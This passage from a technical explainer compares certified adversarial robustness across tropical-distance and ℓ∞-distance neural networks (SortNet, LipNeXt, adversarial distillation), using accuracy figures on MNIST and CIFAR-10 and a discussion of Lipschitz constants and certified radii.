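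De Palma's results for ReLU networks may also be out of date. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train the new network to match the teacher's class scores instead of its features. They claim the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks, and a gain of up to 5.40 points over matching features in a like-for-like comparison.

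A comparison with De Palma's teacher networks shows how much accuracy certified networks still lose. At 8/255 the teacher classified 78.16% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 41.62% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify none of the first 500 images. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% almost equals the teacher's accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 23 points lower than the teacher's. Larger adversarially trained networks reach up to 71.1% under attack on RobustBench, and no certified method at 8/255 comes close to that.

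Progress on larger 1-Lipschitz networks has come mainly in ℓ2. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to more than a billion parameters and certifies CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 budgets such as 36/255. This is a small guarantee in ℓ∞, because a change of equal size to all 3,072 values of an image stays within that budget only if each value changes by at most about 0.65/255.

### How a tropical layer compares

The 2024 tropical network takes maxima and minima only in its last layer, so its guarantee in pixels, m/(4L), depends on the unknown Lipschitz constant L of the ordinary layers before it. An ℓ∞-distance network is built so that this constant is 1.

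Neurons in an ℓ∞-distance network have no weight that multiplies their input, and their slope never exceeds 1. Unlike in a tropical network, training therefore can't inflate the margins without moving the decision boundary. Enlarging the margin is enough to certify a larger radius, and standard losses already do this.

The published results clearly favour the ℓ∞ designs. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, even the adversarially trained tropical network had an error of 3.21% under PGD. SortNet's error at that budget is provably at most 1.86% on the same test set, against any attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained tropical network had an error of 64.67% at 4/255, while SortNet's is at most 59.61% at twice that budget. The CIFAR-10 comparison is not entirely fair to tropical distance, because the training set-up for those networks was weak. The tropical networks also classified more unaltered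 images correctly, about 70% compared with SortNet's 55%.

A network that uses tropical distance can still be certified. A SortNet neuron outputs half the tropical distance between its input and a centre a if it has no activation, subtracts a from the input, and gives the largest entry of the result a weight of ½ and the smallest a weight of −½. A network could therefore use halved tropical distances in every layer and remain 1-Lipschitz with respect to the pixels. Alternatively, a designer could put the 2024 layer on top of an ℓ∞-distance network, which sets L to 1 and certifies a radius of m/4 in pixels. Either network would have to learn through gradients almost as sparse as those of the ℓ∞-distance network, and would probably lose accuracy on unaltered images, as SortNet does.
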